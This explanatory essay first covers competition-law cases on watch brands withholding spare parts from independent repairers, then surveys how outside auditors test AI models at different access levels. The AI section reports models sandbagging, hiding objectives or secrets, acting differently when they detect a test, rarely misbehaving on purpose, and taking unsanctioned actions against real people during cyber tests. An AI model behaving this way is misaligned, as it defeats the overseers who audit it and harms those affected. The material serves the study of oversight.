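A system that satisfies Article 101 can still break Article 102 if the brand is dominant. The General Court held that a dominant firm's refusal to supply is an abuse only if three conditions are all met:

1. The refusal is likely to eliminate all effective competition on the market.
2. The firm has no objective justification for it.
3. The product is indispensable to the business that asks for it.

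CEAHR argued that the lack of a justification should be enough by itself, and the court disagreed.

The effect of the first condition depends largely on whose competition it protects. The court stated the test in terms of eliminating competition "on the part of the person requesting the goods", but applied it by asking whether effective competition would survive on the market as a whole. These two versions can give opposite results for a watchmaker without parts. Suppose a city has ten authorised repairers for a brand and one independent. If the brand stops supplying the independent, it can no longer compete for most repairs on the brand's watches, but the other ten still compete with each other. The test the court applied therefore favours the brand, whereas a test based only on the independent's position would favour CEAHR.

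The Commission had found that authorised repairers competed with one another and with the brands' own service centres, and that many could spread their costs by working for several brands. Some independent repairers had joined brands' systems during the investigation. CEAHR pointed out that membership of a national association of independent repairers was falling. The court replied that competition law protects competition and does not require anyone to protect "the existence of independent repairers as such".

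CEAHR did not identify, or even allege, a case in which a brand turned away a repairer who met its criteria. This was the biggest gap in its evidence, and the court took it as support for the Commission's view that the systems were open to newcomers. But a watchmaker who reads the equipment list and decides not to apply is never counted as a rejected applicant. The lack of such rejections is therefore fair evidence that brands follow their own criteria, but much weaker evidence that repairers can afford to meet them.

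The court did not examine whether repairers could compete without the brands' parts or whether the refusals harmed consumers. CEAHR had raised both points under the Commission's enforcement guidelines, which prioritize refusals that meet three conditions together. Since the Commission reasonably thought that competition would survive, one condition failed and the court saw no need to consider the others. It therefore left open whether watch owners end up paying more.

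The allegation that the brands had coordinated failed because they had stopped supplying independent repairers at different times over a long period, which suggested separate business decisions. CEAHR wanted the Commission to obtain the minutes of two Swiss trade associations, where it believed the companies had discussed the matter. The court held that the Commission did not have to look for such evidence, because it had no duty to decide whether an infringement existed.

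### Why the judgment does not declare the systems lawful

The General Court was reviewing the Commission's decision not to investigate further. In such decisions, the Commission weighs the importance of the alleged infringement against the chance of proving it and the work required. If officials expected a full inquiry to occupy a team for three years and have a 20% chance of proving an infringement, they could sensibly close the case even though the conduct might be unlawful.

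The court checks whether the Commission considered the complaint properly, got its facts right and avoided manifest error, rather than repeating this weighing. In 2017 it found no manifest error in the Commission's judgment that an abuse was unlikely. CEAHR had to supply the evidence, and several of its arguments failed for lack of it, so the court never had to decide whether they were true.

Lawyers for manufacturers drew a bolder conclusion from the judgment. Real (2018), in *General Court confirms manufacturers' right to set up authorised repair networks*, wrote that even dominant suppliers can refuse parts to unauthorised repairers, and predicted that complaints like CEAHR's would now be harder to win. CMS's *Swiss watchmakers permitted to refuse to supply independent watch repairers* also describes the restriction as permitted. The prediction is sound because the court stated its tests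 in general terms that other manufacturers can cite. But the judgment would give little help to a brand that rejected qualified applicants or whose authorised repairers did not really compete.

According to a more critical post on a British legal blog, *General court allows restrictions on sales of spares to independent repairers* (2018), the judges went further than necessary to decide whether the Commission could drop the case. The post also raises the question of whether the Commission should issue decisions establishing that no infringement is taking place. Such a decision would have given repairers and brands a clear answer, but it would have required the long investigation that the Commission wanted to avoid.

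The Court of Justice never ruled on the dispute. *Watch repairers take antitrust fight against luxury-goods makers to EU's top court* (Newman, 2018) reported in January 2018 that CEAHR was appealing. According to the same legal blog, CEAHR had withdrawn the appeal by early May.

### The Swiss regulator's refusal to investigate

Independent watchmakers also complained in Switzerland. The secretariat of the Swiss competition commission (COMCO) opened a preliminary investigation in October 2014, three months after the European Commission's second rejection. On 28 August 2018, COMCO announced that the secretariat had closed the preliminary investigation and would not open a full one.

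According to COMCO's (2018) summary, the secretariat's reasoning depended on whether a brand required its authorised repairers to sell its watches too. If a brand did not, the secretariat considered its criteria purely about quality, so its system had no appreciable effect on competition. The secretariat thought that the systems of brands that linked repair to sales did appreciably affect competition, but left open whether the brands could justify this. It also thought it quite possible that the brands were dominant in repairs and parts for their own watches, and that a refusal to supply could be an abuse.

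The secretariat gave several reasons for not opening a full investigation despite those findings. The European Commission had already examined essentially the same systems, and a Swiss investigation would run counter to its decision. The brands that linked repair to sales had offered justifications that were not implausible, and the secretariat expected them to repeat the same arguments in more detail. Independent watchmakers could also apply to the brands that did not link the two.

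The secretariat relied too heavily on the European decision. The Commission stopped investigating because it expected to find no infringement, so its decision is weak evidence of what a full Swiss inquiry would have found. The option of applying to other brands doesn't help much either, since their parts are rarely interchangeable.

COMCO's secretariat left unresolved whether the brands that linked repair to sales had abused their dominant positions. Swissinfo's *COMCO declines to investigate watchmakers over cartel claims* made the outcome sound firmer, reporting that, according to COMCO, the six companies had not abused their dominant positions.

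In another dispute, the Swiss competition authority, COMCO, approved a settlement at the end of 2013 that required ETA, Swatch Group's movement maker, to deliver fixed quantities of mechanical movements to its existing customers until the end of 2019. COMCO (2020) imposed no further duty, although it still considered ETA dominant. A temporary duty helps buyers who can use the time to find another supplier, but it would help independent repairers less because they generally have no other source of original parts.

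### Cousins v Swatch

A Swiss court, not the English court Cousins wanted, decided whether the Swiss company Swatch Group had broken EU and UK competition law by cutting off parts to Cousins, a British wholesaler. Cousins threatened on 16 March 2016 to sue in England. Swatch Group sued first, on 19 April, asking the Commercial Court of Bern to declare that it owed Cousins neither parts nor damages. Cousins filed its English claim ten days later. Under the Lugano Convention, a treaty on cross-border lawsuits, that claim had to wait while the Swiss courts settled whether Bern had jurisdiction. In 2019 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court held that it did.

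The English judge Green quotes the Bern court's judgment of 22 December 2021 at length. The Bern court held that Swatch Group had decided on its own to stop supplying wholesalers, so there was no agreement to examine under Article 101. It then turned to Article 102 and distinguished earlier European cases in which a dominant supplier had cut off a customer, including *Hugin*, which concerned spare parts for cash registers. It said the suppliers in those cases had extended their power into another market, whereas Swatch Group had merely reorganised its own sales.

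The court also thought that a wholesaler added too little value to deserve protection. It contrasted Cousins with a cinema, which needs films for its business and shows them to the public. Cousins only passed parts along to repairers, and the court did not consider the convenience of ordering many brands from one place to be "significant value creation".

Drawing on German case law, the Bern court accepted that the answer could change if a manufacturer took over all repairs as well as all parts distribution, because that would create a monopoly in repair. The ruling for Swatch Group therefore relied on competition among authorised repairers. To show that competition remained and the system was open, the court cited paragraph 97 of *CEAHR v Commission* as the European court's own assessment. But in that paragraph the General Court was only listing factors the Commission had relied on when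 estimating its chances of establishing an infringement, not making a finding about the market.

Evidence from Britain could have tested that finding, but the Bern court had declined to order disclosure of the figures Cousins requested, including Swatch Group's delivery times.

Cousins objected that the Bern court had ignored its evidence about the benefits of wholesalers. It said that it offered one place to order and supplied authorised repairers and even Swatch Group itself. It also argued that trade in parts between countries would disappear, because authorised repairers lacked the logistics and know-how to sell to each other. On appeal, it disputed that a dominant company always has a good reason to cut off wholesalers when it changes its distribution. The Federal Supreme Court dismissed the appeal on 13 September 2022. In Green's reading, the judges thought Cousins was really disputing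 the Bern court's legal assessment and had no substantial complaint of unfairness.

Cousins then revived its English claim and argued that the Swiss courts had denied it a fair trial. Green rejected that argument in March 2024. The Lugano Convention bars courts from reviewing the substance of a foreign judgment, and he found that the Bern court had considered Cousins's evidence, even if its dismissal was "somewhat terse". Cousins had also agreed to do without an oral hearing.

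Finally, Cousins argued that UK competition law could now depart from EU law. Green called this opportunistic, because Cousins had told the Bern court there was no reason for the two to diverge. He ruled only that the Swiss judgments bound Cousins, so he never considered whether the loss of wholesalers had made repairs in Britain slower or more expensive.

### The American decree of 1960

American authorities restricted Rolex's control of parts long before the European complaint, but their main target was a cartel. Swiss watch companies had signed the Collective Convention, which aimed to protect the Swiss industry and hold back foreign rivals. In 1954 the US government sued more than twenty companies and associations, accusing them of fixing minimum prices for watches and maximum prices for repair parts, controlling the distribution and use of parts, and boycotting anyone who broke the rules.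 Rolex's American importer and several others settled in 1960, without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing.

The *Final Judgment* of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York set the terms of that settlement. It barred an importer from restricting how buyers used its parts, agreeing with resellers on mark-ups or on whom they could supply, or refusing to sell to a customer solely because of that customer's pricing. The importer could otherwise choose its customers freely.

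Rolex's later terms for independent watchmakers conflicted with this because they controlled the use, resale and mark-up of parts. The Department of Justice's *Memorandum Of United States In Response to Motion of Rolex Watch U.S.A* (2006) dates the start of the violation to about 1996. The $750,000 settlement comes to roughly $75,000 for each year of breach, probably a minor expense for a company of Rolex's size.

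### Why the Justice Department gave the decree up

While the Department pursued Rolex for breaking the decree, it also supported Rolex's request to end the decree. The Collective Convention no longer existed, and the industry had changed greatly. Cheap American watches, then quartz watches from Japan and Hong Kong, had reduced Switzerland's share of world supply to about 6% by the early 1990s.

Antitrust law had also changed. In 1960, courts would probably have automatically condemned a manufacturer's restrictions on its distributors and repairers. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1977, they had increasingly weighed such restrictions case by case under the "rule of reason". The argument for leniency is that a restriction within one brand can help that brand compete with others. For instance, a repairer is more willing to invest in training if untrained rivals cannot undercut its prices.

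Most of those who submitted comments opposed ending the decree. The Department of Justice's *Response of United States to Public Comments* (2007) counts 148 comments, most of them from independent watchmakers. But 108 were identical letters from members of one trade guild, so the total exaggerates the range of opinion. The board of AWCI, the American watchmakers' trade body, did not oppose ending the decree.

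According to the form letter, Swiss companies sold only 6% of watches in the United States but 99% of luxury watches. The Department gave no market share figure of its own, but replied with a list of 30 luxury watchmakers from other countries and noted that 13 separately owned Swiss companies competed to sell watches priced above $1,500. It added that antitrust law deals with individual firms and cartels, not nationalities.

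That is a good answer to concerns about a new cartel, but not to concerns about losing Rolex parts, which rival brands cannot supply. In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), the Supreme Court had held that competition in selling machines does not automatically rule out market power over their parts and service. The Department did not discuss that case and relied on competition between brands, much as the European Commission had in the 2008 decision that the General Court later annulled.

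Many watchmakers feared losing their supply of parts. One commenter, Christina LeDoux, predicted that brands would "gradually stop supplying" parts once the decree ended. The Department answered that the decree had never required brands to supply anyone. Rolex could already refuse a watchmaker for almost any reason other than the watchmaker's pricing or sales policies.

The text of the decree supports the Department on this point. If Rolex later closed many independent accounts, as watchmakers recall, the decree would probably not have prevented it. The decree had protected watchmakers by limiting the conditions Rolex could attach to the parts it did sell.

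The Department also listed legitimate reasons for a brand to refuse a customer, including tracing counterfeits and maintaining the brand's image by associating only with repairers of a certain quality. American authorities therefore accepted image as a reason for refusing parts ten years before the General Court rejected it in Europe. On 16 January 2007, four days after the Department's response, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York terminated the final judgment (*Order Terminating Final Judgment*, 2007). Watchmakers could still bring their own antitrust claims, but they would have to prove that a restriction did more harm than good.

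### The French fine and the counterfeiting defence

In December 2023 the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Rolex €91.6 million for forbidding its authorised French retailers to sell new watches online. Rolex argued that the ban protected customers from counterfeits and kept watches from reaching sellers outside its authorised network. The authority accepted those aims but found a total ban excessive, because competing brands with the same problems allowed online sales under certain conditions.

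Rolex's defence failed because it had less restrictive options. The General Court had accepted the watch brands' counterfeiting argument for lack of evidence against it, whereas the French authority tested Rolex's justification by comparing the company with its rivals. The outcome can therefore depend heavily on whether an authority tests a justification, although the French decision does not establish that withholding parts is unlawful.

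An authority could make the same comparison for spare parts, since at least one brand told the Swiss commission that it supplied all independent watchmakers. If brands that did so had no more trouble with counterfeits than the others, counterfeiting would be a much weaker reason for refusing parts.

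## What an AI auditor can find at each level of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. As with Swatch Group's three levels of approval for repairers, more demanding work calls for a higher level. Level 1 might be enough for a minor update to an existing model, while a model far more capable than its predecessors might call for level 3.

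### The three access levels

Each level specifies what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how long the work may take. Levels 2 and 3 each include everything in the level below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries and answers, written-out reasoning, versions saved during training, a version without training to refuse harmful requests, and a switch for the safety filters | Topics excluded from the training data, the developer's standing instructions to the model, details of its safeguards, and brief statements about its own tests | At least 20 |
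| 2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks words, the probabilities of those words, and the filters' responses | Settings, connected tools, and the methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 |
| 3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator defines, and full access to the filters | A detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, and rules for staff access | More than 20 |

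Level 1 is a generous form of black-box access. If an ordinary chatbot refuses to help with a cyberattack, the evaluator learns little about its abilities. A version without refusal training will attempt the task, so the evaluator can measure how well it does. The model's written-out reasoning can also help show whether a poor result comes from inability or from holding back.

Level 1 therefore suits questions about what a model can do when prompted in a known way. The results depend heavily on the evaluator's skill at prompting, and Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators at this level to find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger in the input that changes the model's behaviour.

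At level 2, an evaluator learns more from each query by seeing probabilities. When a model answers a question wrongly, an evaluator at level 1 sees only the wrong answer, while one at level 2 might also see that the right answer had a probability of 40%, and so needs fewer repetitions to measure the model's ability. The evaluator can also better estimate the most the model could do, because fine-tuning can bring out abilities that it does not show when asked. But the evaluator still cannot trace how the model reached an answer.

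An evaluator at level 3 can look for activation patterns that accompany lying, use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, and check the developer's test transcripts for mistakes. Charnock and colleagues expect this level to give the most accurate results, but they wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. The evidence for its benefits therefore comes mainly from open models.

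The three levels cover a model and documents about it, but not the developer's working systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) observes that most outside evaluators have had no access to those systems, which makes it hard to judge whether a developer's internal safeguards are sufficient. For example, the evaluators who investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could not directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was also so large that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Access to activations would not have solved either problem.

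### Why queries alone may not be enough

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient. At the time, outside audits of leading models relied mainly on queries. They noted that there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. A vocabulary of 10,000 words, for example, allows 10⁸⁰ different 20-word prompts. An auditor can try only a tiny selection, and the choice of prompts affects the result.

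An auditor who can only query a system also cannot tell which component produced an answer, such as whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked its reply. The difference matters because someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates models, gives a newer reason for deeper access. Some models can tell a test from real use and may behave better during the test, which makes good behaviour weaker evidence of safety. This is a serious problem for black-box audits, but Apollo is not a neutral source, because it would benefit from deeper access and three of its researchers co-wrote the 2024 paper.

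*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review, agrees with Casper and colleagues that output-only audits are insufficient for rigorous safety assessment. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on backdoors and secret loyalties in models, concludes that white-box methods can often detect backdoors that black-box tests miss, and recommends combining those methods with audits of the training data.

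Casper and colleagues mainly show which techniques each kind of access makes possible. They do not measure how much more auditors find with those techniques, and the difference varies a great deal depending on the fault.

### A failure that occurs once in 100,000 queries

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in 100,000, and an auditor's queries resemble those of real users. The chance that a single query misses the failure is 0.99999, so the chance that *n* independent queries all miss it is 0.99999ⁿ. With 10,000 queries, the chance of finding it is

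1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5%. For a 95% chance, 0.99999ⁿ must fall to 0.05, which takes about 300,000 queries. An auditor who sees no failure in 10,000 queries can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the true rate. If users send the model a billion queries a day, it will fail about 10,000 times a day.

Whether deeper access would shorten the search depends on how the failure is spread across queries. Two extreme cases have the same average rate:

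- **Every query carries a small risk.** The model picks its words partly at random, and each query has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the dangerous answer. An auditor who knows which answer to look for and can read its probability could find the problem with one query.
- **One query in 100,000 contains a trigger.** That query always produces the dangerous answer, and the others never do. Reading probabilities for ordinary queries reveals nothing, so the auditor still has to find the trigger.

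Many real failures probably lie between these cases. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method for predicting such failures in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measured how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, tracked how the highest of these probabilities rose as they added queries, and extended the trend to larger numbers of queries.

The method assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Here is an invented example:

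| Number of queries | Highest probability of a harmful answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶, or 1 in a million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The exponent falls from 6 to 4, which multiplies it by two-thirds, and the forecast repeats that multiplication twice. An auditor could therefore learn from 1,000 queries that wider use would probably expose a serious weakness, even if none of the answers was harmful.

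Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts this accurate can be used to warn a developer, but not to certify a model as safe. The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, and it relies on only the ten highest probabilities. Most of their experiments used output probabilities, which are available at level 2, so an auditor would not need the weights.

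Gradients can also help by showing where to search. Suppose all the failures occur in one kind of query that makes up a thousandth of the total. Within that group, the failure rate is 1 in 100, so about 300 queries give a 95% chance of finding a failure. Gradients might point the auditor to that group, making the search a thousand times shorter, but so might the training data or records of real use.

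Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods on events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to give a useful estimate. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs.

The best methods used gradients to favour inputs that made the event more likely, then corrected the estimate for that bias. Other methods fitted a statistical curve to the model's activations or output scores and estimated the event's probability from the curve's extreme end. They did less well, but still beat plain sampling. The models were tiny, with at most four layers, and the event was always one exact word or word fragment. An auditor looking for "dangerous advice" in a large model has a much vaguer target.

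More recent work has not removed these limits. Parulekar and Liu (2026) also used small models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They note that searches through possible inputs often find no examples of the rarest events and so estimate their probability as zero, which would falsely reassure an auditor.

Their own method searches through activations and divides a rare event into more common steps. If each of five steps succeeds one time in ten, the whole event has a probability of 1 in 100,000, but each step is easy to measure. In most of their tests, their method was less biased than an older one that also used activations. But the older method tended to overestimate risk, which Parulekar and Liu think may be preferable in audits for catastrophic harm.

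None of these methods helps much if the auditor cannot describe the failure in advance, or if the failure appears only after hours of work with real tools. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared only after an initial review, during monitored use inside the company.

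A model might also choose to misbehave very rarely. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its safety tests, covers whether the model can intentionally take an action at a very low rate. A model with that ability could make tests that sample its outputs much less useful, which would give an auditor more reason to examine its internals.

### Experiments in which deeper access helped

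In simulated audits, Goyal and colleagues separately varied the auditor's access, number of queries and computing power. One task was to detect when a developer swaps a model's answers, as a bank would if it reported the model's decision on one loan applicant as its decision on another. They trained 1,500 small models that sort inputs into two classes, then trained a detector to tell honest answers from swapped ones.

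The detector's score is the chance that it rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When the detector saw only the model's final decision, it scored about 0.5 regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it had. Adding the model's raw score and then all its internal layers raised the average to roughly 0.69, which is still far from reliable.

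A second task was to detect lies told by four large language models. Adding the activations closest to the output raised the average score by 0.13, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less:

| Examples for training the detector | Without activations | With one layer of activations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many examples almost made up for the missing activations. For Mistral, one of the four models, extra examples made up for them fully. These results only partly support Charnock and colleagues' suggestion that different kinds of access do not appear to replace one another.

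The detector scored high only on the kind of lie it had trained on. With full access and the most data, its average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new kinds. For some kinds of lie, more access made the results worse, possibly because the detector learned details specific to its training examples. A real auditor would not know what kind of lie to expect.

Auditing games test people instead of automatic detectors. One team plants a fault in a model and other teams try to find it. In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues report that access to the weights and training data led to success, while a team that could only send queries failed. Because access to the weights came with access to the training data, the result does not show which of the two mattered.

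The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a harder auditing game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A team of three or four auditors examined five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they hid their real abilities during tests.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and recommended one of the sandbagging models as the only one fit for release.

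In the second phase, the auditors had 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune the models. They classified two of the five correctly, still fewer than the 2.5 expected from coin tosses. They caught the sandbagging model they had previously trusted and cleared one honest model, but lost confidence in their earlier, correct verdict on the other sandbagging model.

Fine-tuning worked better than these totals suggest. Fine-tuning on a single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The auditors ran out of time before trying it on every model and task, and a later analysis found that they could probably have caught both. But fine-tuning sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so a jump in performance did not prove that a model was.

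The detectors that read activations correctly pointed to one sandbagging model, but they also reacted to harmless habits, such as using double negatives, that the opposing team had trained into some models. The auditors did not trust the detectors enough to rely on them.

Charnock and colleagues cite this game as evidence for white-box access, but fine-tuning on the auditor's own examples belongs to level 2 of their scale. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. Studies that compare "white-box" and "black-box" methods can therefore be comparing different kinds of access.

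### Experiments in which queries did as well or better

Queries are usually enough to measure whether a model treats two groups differently. Goyal and colleagues tested this on 1,650 small models, using a detector that estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for the two groups. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the detector was reasonably large, while access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap can be calculated from the model's outputs.

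More surprisingly, black-box methods have also worked best at finding hidden behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour each time. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

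| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that wrote many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a white-box tool that altered activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The last tool did harm because it often made models confess to faults they did not have. Other white-box tools did better. On the easiest group of models, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for ordinary chat. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they averaged almost four percentage points less than ordinary chat.

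These results depend on the auditor's skill as well as its access. In one case, a white-box tool pointed to competitive programming, but the agent did not realize that the model was cheating on programming tests. A more capable agent or an expert human might have made the connection. The study is good evidence that access to a model's internals is of little use to an auditor who cannot interpret them.

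Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three types of model to use a secret while denying they knew it. For example, one type answered questions on the assumption that the user was a woman. A smaller AI then tried to guess the secret. When the models had to continue partly written conversations, the guesses were right more than 90% of the time for two of the three types. White-box tools also improved the guesses, but by less.

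One reason is that a model may refuse to answer a direct question without using the secret, so its activations at that moment contain no trace of it. The researchers also found that an earlier version of their training biased one type of model's activations towards the secret, which made the white-box tools look unrealistically good on that type. Adding ordinary conversations to the training data fixed this. Experiments with planted secrets can therefore exaggerate how well white-box methods would find a fault that arose naturally.

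An auditor may need more than the access an ordinary customer gets. The best black-box tools in both studies let the auditor write part of the model's side of the conversation or drop the usual chat format, and a developer may not offer either option to the public. But a developer could allow both without revealing any activations or weights, so it would be conceding fairly little.

Auditors can find some serious faults just by watching what a model does. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), the Institute changed its evaluation procedures as a result. Evaluators can notice such actions without access to the model's activations, although activations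 might help explain them.

### What open models allow anyone to study

Most of the experiments on language models used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *AuditBench* is based on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and the UK game used models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Researchers with the weights can read activations, compute gradients and retrain a model without asking its developer. They can also plant a fault, check whether an auditor finds it, and publish the altered model so that others can repeat the test.

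Researchers who can download a model are closer to the position of a watchmaker with a watch on the bench. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) contrasts such models with closed ones, which outside researchers often have to study through queries. But downloading a model does not give researchers everything at level 3, because the developer may still keep its training data and internal test reports secret.

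Methods developed on open models carry over to closed ones better than measurements do. A lie detector that works on Llama's activations might work on a closed model, but someone would have to retrain it on that model's activations, and its accuracy could be quite different. With only the text of replies, the detectors in the study by Goyal and colleagues scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Google's Gemma. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral and 0.08 for Gemma. An access rule based on one of these models could easily be wrong for the other, and there is even less reason to expect it to fit a closed model.

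An auditor can also use full access to an open model to design difficult inputs, then send them to a closed model as ordinary queries. A failure reveals a weakness in the closed model, but a pass is much less informative because the inputs exploited the details of a different model.

### Comparing a spare part with a model's weights

A new winding stem lets a repairer restore one watch. It reveals little about the design, since the repairer could have measured the old stem, and it does not help anyone make the rest of the movement. A brand that sells a stem to the wrong person therefore loses control of only that part. Developers have a much stronger reason to withhold weights, because a leak would cost them control of the whole product.

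A watch repairer already has the watch and can take the movement apart without the brand's permission. In AI auditing terms, the repairer has white-box access and lacks only a replacement part. An AI auditor, who needs no replacement part, must get permission to look inside the model.

Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets an auditor run any analysis on a model, including its internals, but not copy its weights. By their account, this allows every technique that full white-box access does, apart from copying. The risk of losing the whole product is therefore a good reason to refuse auditors a copy, but a weaker reason to refuse them the analysis if the developer can prevent leaks.

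How much access an audit needs depends on its question:

| Question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Does the model treat two groups differently? | Black-box, with many queries |
| Can the model carry out a dangerous task? | Black-box, with a version that does not refuse; fine-tuning gives a better upper limit |
| Is the model hiding an ability? | Fine-tuning, with activations as possible extra evidence |
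| Is the developer passing off false answers as the model's own? | At least grey-box, and preferably white-box |
| Does the model contain a backdoor? | White-box, together with the training data |
| Do the developer's internal safeguards work? | Documents, records and live systems, as well as the model |

The evidence that white-box access helps auditors is strongest for backdoors and false answers. It is mixed for hidden objectives and lies, where well-designed queries sometimes work better and detectors often fail on unfamiliar cases.

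The table is most useful when the auditor knows what to look for. A repairer can usually work out which part has failed before ordering a new one, so a brand can sensibly supply only the parts each job needs. An auditor searching for any serious hidden fault cannot tell in advance which kind of access will reveal it. If the developer allows only queries and the auditor finds nothing, the model might still contain a backdoor.

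## How AI developers choose their evaluators and set the terms

An evaluator who needs more than the public version of a model has to ask the developer, who can usually refuse. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside access to leading models depends on the developer's discretion. The two sides almost always negotiate a confidential contract for each evaluation, so regulators and the public rarely see the terms.

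Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper. These organizations test AI models and would benefit from better access, but their staff also know about contracts that few outsiders have read. Where the writers found no published source, they relied on their own experience.

### Whom developers invite

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work for outsiders. In one of these, independent evaluation, an outside organisation tests a model with its own methods. For GPT-5, the subjects included cyberattacks, deception and the planning of laboratory work. In two of OpenAI's examples, the non-profit METR tested how long a task a model could complete, and SecureBio, which studies biological risks, ran a virology test.

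In a methodology review, outsiders check tests that the developer ran. OpenAI chose this approach for its open-weight model gpt-oss. It fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. It spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with reviewers, changed the procedure after their comments, and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations. OpenAI argued that few organisations outside the major AI companies could have run such large experiments. That is plausible, but reviewers who cannot repeat an experiment have to trust the developer's record.

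Individual experts do the third kind of work. Biologists, for instance, tried their own scenarios on a version of GPT-5 that answers harmful requests and scored how much its advice would help a novice.

OpenAI writes that it wants to support "a diverse group of qualified assessor organizations", but its post does not define "qualified" or describe a way to apply. An evaluator whom OpenAI has not approached cannot tell from the post whether the obstacle is expertise, security or the lack of a contact at the company. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, leaves similar room for choice in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which recommends outside assessments "where appropriate".

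Anthropic has also worked with named evaluators, while Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them. The table combines accounts from OpenAI, Brundage and colleagues, and Charnock and colleagues.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, the security firm Irregular, and British and American government institutes | METR, Apollo Research, and British and American government institutes | Usually unnamed |
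| Examples of deeper access | Written-out reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards, unpublished risk assessments | Test results, deployment information and descriptions of safeguards, for a review of a risk report | Little public detail |
| Example of time allowed | Several weeks to review the work on gpt-oss | Less than a week for two evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Little public detail |
| Publication | OpenAI reviews and approves reports | METR has published a review of Anthropic's risk report | Unclear whether testers may discuss their work |

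The table lists examples, so it can't be used to rank the companies. Reviewing documents and testing a new model take different amounts of time, and OpenAI may have given other evaluators less time than the reviewers of gpt-oss had. Other developers use outside assessment less, or less regularly. Brundage and colleagues describe its use by Meta, Mistral and xAI as more variable, and knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before their release.

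### Which version evaluators test, and for how long

By default, OpenAI gives evaluators the models it intends to release, and it grants deeper access when it considers the evaluation to require it. For GPT-5, evaluators received early versions of the model, and those assessing cyberattack and biological risks could test it with and without its safeguards. Several organisations could also read its written-out reasoning, which OpenAI says helped them identify sandbagging and scheming they might otherwise have missed.

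According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators rarely see a model's reasoning, and some trials gave them only selected examples of it. The deepest arrangements Brundage and colleagues knew of in January 2026 combined ordinary queries with a few unpublished documents, the model's reasoning, a version of the model that does not refuse requests, one staff interview and private assurances from the company. Most of this belongs to the lowest of the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose, and none of it includes activations or gradients.

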